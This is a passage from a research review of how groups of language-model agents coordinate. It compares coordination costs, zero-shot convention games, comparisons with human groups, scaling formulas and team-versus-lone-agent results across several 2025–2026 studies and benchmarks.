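| II | Compute running totals | The second agent needs the first agent's total, 13. The third needs the total so far, 22. |
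| III | Sort all the numbers | Any number may belong anywhere in the list, so every agent may need data from every other. |

For the baseline, one agent received the whole input and answered alone. Liu and colleagues then calculated what they call the relative coordination cost:

cost = 1 − SR(k agents) ÷ SR(1 agent)

The success rate (SR) of a group is the share of its agents that submit the right answer. On Level III, a single instance of GPT-OSS-120B had an SR of 80% and pairs had an SR of 41%, a relative drop of 49% (1 − 41/80).

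Each cell in the next table shows GPT-OSS-120B's success rate alone, its success rate as a group and, in brackets, the cost.

| Agents | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% → 82.0% (15%) | 90.0% → 62.0% (31%) | 80.0% → 41.0% (49%) |
| 10 | 76.7% → 51.3% (33%) | 73.3% → 22.0% (70%) | 60.0% → 9.0% (85%) |
| 50 | 33.3% → 18.0% (46%) | 30.0% → 6.0% (80%) | 26.7% → 0% (100%) |
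| 100 | 20.0% → 10.0% (50%) | 13.3% → 5.0% (62%) | 10.0% → 0% (100%) |

Averaged over all six sizes, a single agent's success rate falls from 64% on Level I to 49% on Level III, while the groups' rate falls from 46% to 13%. Coordination therefore explains most of the added difficulty that groups face on the harder levels.

It does not explain everything in the table. The total input grows with the number of agents, so the lone agent also does much worse in the lower rows. The cost formula accounts for this by comparing the group and the lone agent on the same input, but it may still make the groups look better than they are. Each member's share of the data stays small, so a group that divided the work well should overtake the lone agent on large inputs, but none did.

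The exact percentages are less certain, because Liu and colleagues ran each group configuration only once and two of their tables are inconsistent. GPT-OSS-120B's average success rate in pairs is 62% in the figures above but 34% in their overall results. With the lower figure, the average drop in success for pairs would be about 61% instead of 31%.

The other two models were DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. All three date from August or September 2025. Liu and colleagues left out closed commercial models because of the expense. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best, averaging a 37% success rate across all tasks and group sizes.

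### Why the groups failed

Context length was rarely the problem. An agent's share of the data averaged 312 tokens, so 100 shares come to about 31,000 tokens, well within the models' context windows of 128,000. On most tasks, every agent could have sent its full share to all the others, and each would then have had the same problem to solve as the lone agent.

The agents often organised themselves sensibly. When 20 DeepSeek agents had to find the largest number, nearly all of them sent their results to Agent 0. To compute running totals, they wrote mostly to their neighbours. However, the prompts for some tasks had suggested choosing a leader or exchanging data with neighbours.

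Liu and colleagues conclude that agents gather information well but fail to combine it. Part of their evidence is that DeepSeek scored 88% for partial correctness on Level I but only 62% for full correctness. This gap doesn't show whether the agents failed at gathering or combining, because an agent that has gathered only some of the numbers can still come close to the right average.

They also reviewed about 300 runs. The most common failure, in 37% of the runs, was that agents submitted before they had enough data. One agent in a group of 100 answered after hearing from only 28 others, and gave 208 instead of 114. An agent that submitted also left the conversation, so it could not help anyone still working. In 30% of the runs, agents submitted different answers. In 29%, an agent had all the data but calculated wrongly, in one case reporting 619 instead of 620. A run could have several of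 these faults.

Groups in which one agent received an unusually large share of the messages did worse, especially on Level III, where none succeeded. Liu and colleagues think these agents became overwhelmed. But their comparison mixes groups of different sizes, so such agents may have appeared more often in groups that were already too large to succeed.

### Two half-maps of one maze

Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. In the paired version, each agent had a map with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents could write to each other in any format but had to agree on every move.

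Each model also solved mazes alone, once with the complete map and once with both half-maps. The second condition matters most because the lone agent has to combine the same half-maps as the pair. About a third of the models did noticeably worse with two half-maps than with a complete map. Nearly all did worse still when they had to work with a copy of themselves.

The score is 1 for reaching the maze's goal and lower for stopping short. Pairs of OpenAI's o3 averaged 0.88 and pairs of xAI's Grok-3-mini 0.90, but pairs of GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.39. Both o3 and GPT-4.1-mini could solve the mazes alone.

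In one failed attempt, two copies of Grok 3 wrote coordinates in different orders, one with the row first and the other with the column first. Neither noticed, because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in both orders. The first agent then accepted that an open cell on its own map was a wall, because its partner had described a wall at (1,2).

The opening message made a large difference. The pair of o3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 wrote first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. Typically, o3 opened by listing every cell it could see and stating how it numbered them, while GPT-4.1-mini suggested discussing the cells around the start. When GPT-4.1-mini opened this way, o3 tended to adopt the same loose style.

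Davidson and colleagues then let o3 write only the first message before another copy of GPT-4.1-mini took its place. This substantially improved the result, although o3 had only half the map and so could not have given away the route. Bringing o3 in after two weak agents had been talking for several turns helped less. The weaker model could evidently use a shared coordinate system but often failed to set one up.

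Communication may not explain the whole gap between lone agents and pairs. A lone agent planned its whole route and could review it before submitting, while a pair carried out each move as soon as both agents agreed. Lone agents and pairs were both told to hurry because their game was "timed for speed", but haste probably harms a pair more because it has to agree on its terms before it can plan. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025.

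### Conventions that nobody agreed on

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) studied games in which independently developed agents have to coordinate without any discussion beforehand. They call this zero-shot coordination.

In the game Cat & Dog, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The two share all points. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong guess loses 10. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off, which uses no points, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also quit, which earns a point or less.

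If both players knew that "on" meant "cat", signalling would earn them 10 every time. But "on" could just as well mean "dog". If the chance that their conventions match is q, signalling earns on average

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points, so signalling is better only if q is above 75%. With an unknown partner and no reason to prefer either meaning, q is 50% and signalling gains zero points on average, so Alice should remove the wall.

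Most of the models did not reason this way. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, called the choice arbitrary but then decided that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant "dog". The prompt had instructed agents to aim to score well with the other agents' strategies they would face. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, usually made the safe choice, although they are weaker than GPT-5.2 at mathematics and programming.

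Hayler and colleagues also changed the wording without changing the game, as other researchers had done by renaming the objects in Blocksworld. A player that understood the problem would have chosen the same way each time. When the signals became red and blue lights instead of "on" and "off", the GPT models removed the wall more often and Qwen3-14B removed it less often. Translating the game into German also changed some models' choices.

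In another variation, each agent read in its prompt that its partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, although the information could have helped, since two copies might find the same convention natural. It also turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so even a copy could not have learned from the light which animal that was.

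Across nine such games, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven, even when each played with itself. But shared meanings sometimes helped. In a game of hints and guesses based on ordinary word associations, agents did as well as people had in an earlier study. Meaning becomes a problem when it competes with another clue. In a game where both players had to choose the same lever, one lever paid slightly more and another had a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the higher payment and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, so each would have succeeded with a partner that reasoned the same way.

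An unfamiliar partner can also be a different kind of program. In *On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning*, Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir divided the clues of a logic puzzle among three agents and had an LLM orchestrator question them. The orchestrator solved the puzzle when the agents were also language models. When they were strictly logical programs, it repeated similar questions and got stuck. But the LLM agents had sometimes ruled out answers that their own clues did not exclude, so the success came partly from unjustified guesses. The experiment used only one puzzle, so it shows that a mixed group can fail in this way but not how often.

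### How people do in the same kind of game

A model's failure at an awkward game is more informative if people succeed at it. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, compared groups of models with human groups from an earlier experiment. The 2 to 17 players each choose a number without communicating, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round they learn either whether the sum was too high or too low, or exactly how far off it was.

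Suppose three players each choose 25 and the target is 60. Their sum is 75, which is 15 too high. If every player subtracts 15, the new sum is 30, which is 30 too low. If they all then add 30, the sum is 120. In general, when n players each correct the whole error e, the next error is

e − ne = −(n − 1)e

With three players, the error doubles and changes direction every round. The group would finish at once if each player subtracted 5, or if one subtracted 15 and the others did nothing.

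The table shows the average number of rounds to a solution, counting unsolved games as 15. The models reasoned in writing before choosing.

| Group size and feedback | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3, exact error | 4.3 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 2–3, direction only | 9.3 | 6.7 | 8.1 |
| 4–7, exact error | 8.7 | 8.4 | 13.7 |
| 4–7, direction only | 10.8 | 10.5 | 11.6 |
| 10–17, exact error | 11.1 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
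| 10–17, direction only | 12.9 | 12.6 | 14.6 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 roughly matched people in most conditions and beat them in small groups that learned only the direction of the error, so people are not clearly better overall. Their clearest advantage was in using the exact error, which helped people at every group size but helped the models inconsistently.

On average, human groups corrected about 77% of the error after each round, whereas groups of models corrected about 139% and so overshot. In the largest groups with exact feedback, 19% of people kept the same number for a whole game, which left fewer players to coordinate. No model did this. People also improved over successive games, by about half a round per game with exact feedback, while most models barely improved and Gemini got worse.

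### Instructions, messages or training

These failures could come from poor instructions, poor communication, or a general inability to handle unfamiliar partners. The experiments that changed one thing at a time suggest that the cause depends on the task.

Poor instructions do not seem to be the whole problem, because better ones helped only in some cases. In Silo-Bench, adding a round for discussing strategy raised DeepSeek's success from 40% to 47% on Level II and from 12% to 18% on Level III. A suggestion to keep a shared workspace helped groups of 10 or 20 but did not prevent the collapse at 50. In the number game, Maini and colleagues advised small groups of models to adopt consistent roles and adapt how strongly they reacted, but most models then needed more rounds.

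Instructions worked much better in Cat & Dog. Hayler and colleagues gave all the agents the same short text, which advised against strategies that rely on an arbitrary convention, and the agents then consistently removed the wall. The text lowered the failure rate in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2, but it also made agents too cautious in games where they could have built up a convention by playing. The researchers then had a language model search for a better text, using only Cat & Dog and one other game. The resulting advice, to prefer actions that make sense under several possible interpretations, also helped Grok in games outside the search, so a general principle can transfer to new games once agents are given it.

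The maze experiment provides the best evidence for communication as a cause, because one well-written message improved the agents' performance while their weights and maps stayed the same. Communication cannot explain the results of the number game, where nobody may speak, or the wrong calculations by Silo-Bench agents that had all the data.

The strongest evidence for a failure of generalisation comes from Cat & Dog, where changes in wording altered the models' choices even though the best choice stayed the same. But the short text was enough to correct this, so the models could apply the principle but did not do so unprompted.

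Maini and colleagues also tested whether training could change a model's habits, using reinforcement learning to reward Qwen2.5-14B for keeping its number and giving a coherent reason. The untrained model changed its number almost every round, and the final version almost never did. Versions in between often solved more games and needed fewer rounds. The habit of always acting is therefore not fixed in language models. However, the researchers had identified the useful behaviour themselves, and they trained and tested the model on the same game. They would have to test a model on games unlike those in its training to show that it had learned to coordinate in general.

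Hayler and colleagues tested three models from mid-2026 on Cat & Dog. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2, although Sol was much better than earlier OpenAI models at learning the games in ARC-AGI-3. A model that is good at working out an unfamiliar game by itself is evidently not always good at judging what an unfamiliar partner will do.

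## What changes as agents are added: speed, cost and capability

Silo-Bench and the maze experiment divided the information among the agents, so they had to communicate to achieve anything. In ordinary use, a single agent can usually see the whole task, and people add more agents hoping to finish it faster or better.

### Five ways to organise the work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested that hope at Google and MIT. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group:

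- Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs at the end without comparing them.
- In a centralised group, an orchestrator assigns the work and combines the results.
- In a decentralised group, all the agents write to each other until they agree.
- A hybrid group has an orchestrator, but the other agents can also write to each other.

No group had more than four agents. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. To match the budgets, they fixed the maximum total number of turns, so each agent in a group got fewer turns than a lone agent. This does not quite equalise token use, because groups also use tokens to send messages. The researchers estimated that groups needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a lone agent to perform equally well.

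The table shows the lone agent's average success rate and how much two of the arrangements changed it.

| Benchmark | Lone agent | Independent agents | Centralised group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (a junior analyst's work) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (searching the web) | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
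| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

The changes are relative, so +81% on Finance-Agent means success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Decentralised groups did best in web search (+9%) and office tasks (+6%). The average change across all groups and benchmarks was −0.3%, but results differed greatly between tasks.

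Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third studies the firm's operations. A lone agent worked through the same sources in turn and covered them less thoroughly. Crafting in Minecraft, by contrast, is a short sequence in which each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a lone agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and another to do the crafting. The extra jobs used up turns without contributing anything.

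Kim and colleagues conclude that, as a rule of thumb, extra agents tend to stop helping once a lone agent succeeds about 45% of the time. Their full statistical model correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, although it explains only about 37% of the variation in success rates. The 45% threshold is rough, since lone agents were well below it on Terminal-Bench, yet adding an orchestrator made the results much worse. A high success rate also leaves less room for improvement under any arrangement. The experiment used at most four agents, so it did not test what happens in groups of hundreds.

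### How errors spread

*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), Google's announcement of the work, reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for groups with an orchestrator. These figures are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra computing the coordination failures caused. They cannot mean that the groups failed 17.2 or 4.4 times as often as a lone agent, because a lone agent already failed on about half the tasks.

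The paper also uses a simpler measure:

error amplification = group's failure rate ÷ lone agent's failure rate

Independent agents succeeded 37.0% of the time on average and lone agents 46.6%. Their failure rates were therefore 63.0% and 53.4%, which gives an amplification of about 1.2. Kim and colleagues give a range of roughly 1.1 to 1.3 for this measure. Independent agents did make more errors, but far fewer than 17 times as many.

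An orchestrator can stop errors from spreading because it reads each result before using it. Nothing checked the independent agents' results or compared their answers. Voting, which worked for the million-move Tower of Hanoi, might have removed many of their mistakes without an orchestrator. Error amplification also stopped predicting success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the groups, such as their success per turn. The results support checking agents' work, but they are weaker evidence that an orchestrator has to do the checking.

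### Finishing sooner at a higher price

Economists have a formula for the diminishing returns of putting more people on one task. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, applies it to AI agents. If N agents work at once, then

effective effort = N^λ

The exponent λ, which economists call the "stepping on toes" parameter, measures how well the task divides. A hundred agents work a hundred times as fast as one if λ is 1, and no faster than one if λ is 0. According to Understanding AI, Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol, which he considers very close to economists' estimates for human teams.

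| Agents | Effective effort if λ = 0.5 | Effective effort if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 126 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 631 |

Suppose a job takes one agent 1,000 hours. A hundred agents would finish it in 40 to 100 hours, or 10 to 25 times faster. But they would work a total of 4,000 to 10,000 hours, using 4 to 10 times as much computing.

Understanding AI does not describe the measurements behind Ord's estimate, and λ must vary a good deal between tasks as different as financial analysis and crafting. The cost per agent may also change with group size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building applications together used the fewest tokens each in groups of about eight. In larger groups, each agent used more tokens, so the total cost grew faster than the number of agents.

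Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5.5 also suggest that large groups mainly save time. Anthropic published them in September 2026 in the model's system card, its report on testing the model. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training agents with collective rewards, Anthropic tested groups of one to 100 agents on 24-hour tasks and found diminishing returns. The largest gain came between one agent and ten. Understanding AI reports that 100 agents were far ahead of 10 or 30 after two hours, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

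Ten agents caught up with 100, which is good evidence that going from ten to 100 mostly adds speed. The gain was largest between one agent and ten, but nobody reports that a lone agent caught up too, so we can't tell whether that gain was also mostly speed.

A faster group may also achieve things that a slower one cannot. If a software fault will cause damage by tomorrow morning, an agent that needs a week to repair it is no use. Understanding AI similarly argues that a group that runs AI experiments sooner may help produce a better next model, even though the group itself is no more intelligent. Some of the work cannot go faster, however, because adding agents does not shorten the time an experiment takes to run. Noam Brown of OpenAI does not expect groups to speed up AI research a hundredfold any time soon, though he does not rule out a threefold gain.

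### Giving one agent the whole budget

Ord's formula suggests a way to test whether groups add anything besides speed. If λ is below 1, a lone agent with the group's entire budget and enough time to spend it should do better than the group. If the group does better instead, it must be doing something that the lone agent cannot do, or can do only far less efficiently.

Several experiments have compared teams of agents with a single agent, with mixed results. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) used ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. With the same number of model calls, the team did no better than the single agent. With two to three times as much computing, it only matched the single agent, at 73.9%. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested teams in customer service. Under a budget ceiling,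 their success rate was on average 30.5 percentage points below the single agent's, and about three-quarters of that loss came from conversations in which the budget ran out. Without a ceiling, the teams at best tied with the single agent in the cases where the researchers had expected them to help.

In *SwarmBench* (2026), by contrast, a group of agents led by Claude Haiku 4.5 beat a single Haiku agent on three of four kinds of task, even when the single agent could keep revising its work until it had spent as much as the group.

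*Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) used a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, to make AI software run faster. On one task, a team made the software 2.13 times as fast for $300, while a solo agent made it 1.65 times as fast for the same amount. On the other task, the software was already heavily optimised, and both improved it by about 5% for $200, the team in about eight hours and the solo agent in 20. Teamwork therefore increased what the model could achieve on the first task but mainly saved time on the second, although this evidence is weak because the solo agent ran only once on each task.

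Understanding AI reports that in a paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, released on 17 September 2026, groups of agents scored higher on certain benchmarks than single agents with plenty of time and resources. On one task, only the group ever finished. Groups helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way. The description fits *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), by Park, Kontonis and colleagues. In that paper, the agents share a workspace and all receive the same instructions, which include a warning against copying another agent that is also stuck. Each agent logs the score of every attempt, reads what the others are trying, and picks an approach that no other active agent is using.

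The formula N^λ does not apply to a task that a lone agent could never finish, because no amount of extra time would make up for the missing group. But a failed attempt by one agent does not prove that every lone agent would fail. According to Understanding AI, it is an open question whether the result extends beyond a few examples. The largest run so far, with about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, does not settle this because OpenAI did not run one agent alone for comparison.

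### Many small teams

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on why sharing helps. Its 12 tasks included speeding up code for graphics processors, formalising a mathematical proof and exploiting a flaw in a browser, and each had a verifier that could score any attempt. Most of the agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and worked for 12 hours. Teams had no manager or assigned roles, only a forum where agents could post what they had tried and what it scored.

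One can run 100 agents separately and keep the best result, put them all in one team, or run ten teams of ten and keep the best team's result. Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. They also beat one team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one.

The explanation is partly statistical. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent attempts is

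expected best = μ + σ × a_N

where a_N depends only on the number of attempts. It is 0 for one attempt, about 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for 100. On a task about classifying the nodes of a graph, separate agents averaged 52.1 points out of 100 with a standard deviation of 11.8. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula then predicts

- 100 separate agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 ≈ 82
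- ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 ≈ 92

The teams get only a tenth as many attempts, but each attempt is so much better that they still score higher. A single team of 100 gets one attempt, so its expected score is its mean. On all four tasks, that mean was lower with 100 agents than with 64. Wang and colleagues think agents in large teams copy each other until they are all pursuing one solution. However, they ran each large team at most five times, and in the largest teams the forum's index listed only the newest and unread posts.

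Having more attempts cannot fully explain why adding agents raises scores. On eight of the 12 tasks, a team of ten agents scored higher on average than the best of ten agents working separately. Both groups used the same model, running time and scorer, so the difference must come from what the teammates shared. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes.

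Adding an orchestrator made the teams worse on all three tasks where Wang and colleagues report the comparison. The workers could no longer write to each other, had to wait for instructions, and learned of discoveries only through the orchestrator. On a task to locate a source of groundwater pollution, the best of ten orchestrated teams scored 68.4, below the ordinary teams' average of 76.5. Kim and colleagues' orchestrator did well in financial analysis, perhaps because its workers studied different parts of a question and one agent had to combine their findings. When all the agents are trying to improve the same solution, a useful discovery needs to reach the whole team quickly.

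Doubling a lone agent's time on the graph task barely raised its average score, from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after 12. Two agents working together for six hours scored 5.4 points more than one agent in the same time, so they also beat the 12-hour agent at the same cost. In Ord's formula, that would require a λ above 1.

But some of this advantage may come from a fresh start rather than from teamwork. Keeping the better of two separate six-hour attempts also beat making one 12-hour attempt. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) likewise found that agents' progress flattened as their sessions grew longer, whether or not they communicated. On one task, a communicating team led separate agents by 13% at the same spending, and on another it was slightly behind. When a communicating team continued its old sessions for 30 more proposals per agent, its score rose by only 1.4%. It would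 therefore be fairer to compare a group with a lone agent that regularly restarts with a clean context and good notes.

### The ideal decision-maker

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove that there is a limit to what any group can achieve. Suppose a group has to choose an action, and a number called the loss measures how badly the action turns out. Let E stand for all the information that reaches the group from outside, such as the user's request, documents and the output of tools. Then

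group's expected loss ≥ V(E)

where V(E) is the lowest expected loss that any decision rule based on E can achieve. One ideal decision-maker who sees all of E can achieve it, so a group can at best do equally well.

The proof is that, whatever the agents write to each other, the group turns E into an action, perhaps with some randomness. The group is therefore a decision rule based on E, and the ideal decision-maker can choose the best of all such rules. So a critic who only rereads the same documents cannot improve on the ideal decision, but running a program can, because its output is new information.

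A group may fall short of the limit because its messages omit information. Suppose an agent reads contracts and reports only "valid" whenever it thinks a contract is probably valid. It is 90% confident in half of these cases and 60% confident in the other half. The next agent cannot tell the cases apart, so it should assume 75%. The Brier score is one measure of this loss. It adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, so lower is better. Here the expected score rises from 0.33 to 0.375. Ao and colleagues show that the increase equals the average squared distance between the beliefs before and after the message, which here is 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045.

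They also measured such losses with 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Alone, gpt-4.1-mini answered 90.7% correctly. When agents running the same model passed the problem along a chain, the success rate fell to 41.2% with two agents and to 22.5% with five, which is no better than guessing. A chain of three scored 43.5% with ordinary messages and 75.2% when the agents passed on probabilities. This is an unusually harsh test, since most real systems would let the last agent see the original question.

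New information made a large difference only when the model needed it. Searching Wikipedia did not help with the multiple-choice questions, most of which the model could already answer. On questions about invented facts, a tool for looking up those facts raised the model's success rate from 24.3% to 82.7%.

### Why real groups can still beat real agents

The ideal decision-maker draws every conclusion that its information supports, and no language model does that. The statement of a solvable mathematical problem contains everything needed to solve it, so an ideal decision-maker would know the answer at once. A language model has to search for a proof. A hundred agents can search in more places than one agent can, and the theorem does not limit this advantage.

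Real models also don't use everything in their context equally well, and tend to overlook information in the middle of long texts. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes experiments in which structured teams beat a single agent when the input text was full of errors. Dividing the text helped the agents pick out what mattered. Teams helped weaker models more, so the advantage may shrink as models get better at handling long texts.

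Tools matter because the theorem's ideal decision-maker sees every result any agent gets, while a real lone agent sees only the results of its own tests. Ten agents can run ten times as many tests in an hour as one agent, but the lone agent could run just as many in ten hours, so by itself this is an advantage in speed. It becomes an advantage in capability if the lone agent can't make good use of so many results, for example because they no longer fit in its context window. Ao and colleagues also treat the outside information as fixed in advance, whereas real agents choose their next test based on what has already failed.

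The theorem is more useful as a guide to fair comparisons. Ao and colleagues point out that many studies credit teamwork for gains that may come from extra tools, extra documents or a larger shared workspace, and they recommend holding these constant. Wang and colleagues come close to this by comparing a team of ten agents with ten separate agents, where only the forum differs. They found that sharing discoveries can improve a group's best work, at least when a verifier can score every attempt.

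## Groups in open-ended worlds: games, simulated settlements and shared workspaces

When every agent is trying to improve the same solution and a verifier scores each attempt, nobody has to decide who does what. Most long projects are harder to organise, because somebody has to notice that a job needs two people, find the second one, and change the arrangement when it stops working. Researchers have tried to reproduce this problem in games and shared workspaces where agents have different abilities, plenty of time and no preset division of labour.

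### Acting together in ALEM

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduced ALEM, a survival game for a warrior, a forager and a miner. In episodes of up to 10,000 steps, the three agents explore nine levels, gather materials, make tools, build and fight. ALEM extends an earlier game, Craftax, with jobs that need more than one agent. Some require two or three agents to act on the same target in the same step. Others are handovers, where one agent starts a job and another must finish it before a deadline. The game draws these requirements anew for each episode, so agents cannot rely on a memorised pattern.

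The parameter α controls how hard it is to coordinate. An agent that tries another's speciality succeeds with probability 1 − α, so a warrior doing the miner's work succeeds 70% of the time on Easy (α = 0.3) and 10% on Hard (α = 0.9). A higher α also shortens the deadline for handovers, from 9–17 steps on Easy to 3–6 on Hard, and increases the number of jobs that need all three agents. The map and the number of joint jobs stay the same.

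The agents receive the rules and a description of their surroundings as text. They can send messages, keep notes, and see their last eight observations and actions. The table shows the percentage of the available reward that teams earned for ordinary achievements and for those that require coordination. Each team of language models has three copies of one model.

| Team | Ordinary, Easy | Coordination, Easy | Ordinary, Hard | Coordination, Hard |
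|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1% | 18.0% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 7.0% | 11.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.6% | 8.6% | 7.3% | 8.8% |
| Average of 13 language models | 5.7% | 6.6% | 5.6% | 6.9% |
| Agents trained on the game for a billion steps | 21.0% | 22.0% | 13.6% | 17.6% |
| Three people | 25.3% | 28.3% | 24.4% | 18.9% |

The language models' average barely changes with difficulty, but this doesn't show robustness, because most teams never got past the basic achievements and so seldom reached the jobs that α makes harder. The specially trained agents did reach those jobs, and they lost more than a quarter of their overall score between Easy and Hard. The human players were three of the researchers, who already knew the game. They played one session at each level, and their Hard session lasted only 455 steps.

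GPT-5.4 earned the second-highest reward among the language models for ordinary achievements but coordinated worse than several much smaller models. It traded more often than Gemini, so it was not simply ignoring its teammates. Acting in the same step was the hardest requirement. On jobs that give no reward unless agents do this, Gemini earned 18% of the reward and no other model earned more than 9%. On construction, which also requires agents to collect materials and meet at a site, Gemini earned 7% and the others at most 2%.

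Without messages, Gemini's coordination score on Hard fell from 17.5% to 5.3% and Gemma's from 8.8% to 3.8%, while their ordinary scores changed much less. Six teams that mixed different models also averaged 3.3 percentage points lower on coordination than the same models did in teams of copies, although they did slightly better on ordinary achievements. Six teams is a small sample, but the loss is consistent with the difficulty models have with unfamiliar partners in games like Cat & Dog.

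Gemma scored 0.7% on coordination when it was given only the rules of Craftax, and 8.8% when it also received ALEM's rules for joint jobs and a cue at each target. Gemma could therefore make limited use of rules it had not learned from Craftax, but it hardly ever discovered them by playing.

The low scores are partly due to the harness, which writes a new prompt at every step. Agents keep information from more than eight steps back only if it is in their own notes. Similar restrictions lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by a third. The strongest models tested also date from early 2026, so the percentages will probably become outdated before the ranking of difficulties does.

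### AgentWorld and the actions that counted

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 tasks for groups of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game. No character has all the skills and materials a task needs. In one task, lumberjacks in a forest and miners in the mountains have to supply a crafter who makes a pickaxe. Each agent takes one action per round and learns about the others' plans only through chat. The commands are simple, and "attack" alone makes the character walk to the monster, fight it and collect the loot.

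Gemini 3 Flash completed 52% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 45%, GPT-5 Mini 36% and DeepSeek R1-70B 20%. A success rate does not reveal whether the whole group contributed or one agent did everything, so Shu and colleagues also measure what they call causal collaboration effectiveness:

effectiveness = actions that contributed to success ÷ all actions by all agents

To find the contributing actions, a language model starts from the action that achieved the goal and works backwards, asking which earlier actions made it possible, then which actions made those possible. Suppose a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard have to produce a magic staff, and the wizard can craft one from a bead and five sticks. They finish in five rounds, which makes 15 actions, and the tracing produces this graph:

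```
cut logs --> give logs to woodworker --+

+--> make sticks --> give sticks to wizard --> craft staff
ask woodworker for five sticks --------+
```

Six of the 15 actions are on a path to the staff, so effectiveness is 40%. The other nine, such as cutting spare logs or asking again whether the sticks are ready, do not contribute to it. In a real attempt at this task, 12 of 27 actions contributed, or 44%.

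Gemini 3 Flash had the best average, 0.32, from which Shu and colleagues conclude that less than a third of agents' actions contribute to success. This overstates how wasteful the groups were, because a failed task counts as zero however useful most of its actions were. Gemini completed 52% of the tasks and averaged 0.61 on those, which gives about 0.32 overall, so the low figure comes mainly from failed tasks. The scoring is also generous, because the judge has to count any action that helped even somewhat. A person who checked 84 of the judgements agreed with 82% of them.

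Shu and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash under several other conditions:

| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 5.7% |
| Group without messages, following a plan written by people | 17.6% |
| Group without messages | 22.9% |
| One agent with all the roles and items | 28.6% |
| Ordinary group | 52.0% |
| Group directed by an agent that reads every message | 60.0% |

The group did better than the lone agent, but it may also have taken many more actions. The lone agent averaged 28 rounds. If it had one action per round, as each group member did, it took 28 actions, while even a group of three would take about 80. The comparison shows that adding agents helps within a fixed number of rounds, but not that one agent with as many actions would have failed.

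The tasks are also shorter than described. Shu and colleagues say they span more than 50 rounds, but the round limits range from 25 to 55 and average 38. With only ten rounds, Gemini completed 37% of a 35-task subset, compared with 54% under the normal limits. One group of 20 agents finished a trading task in six rounds.

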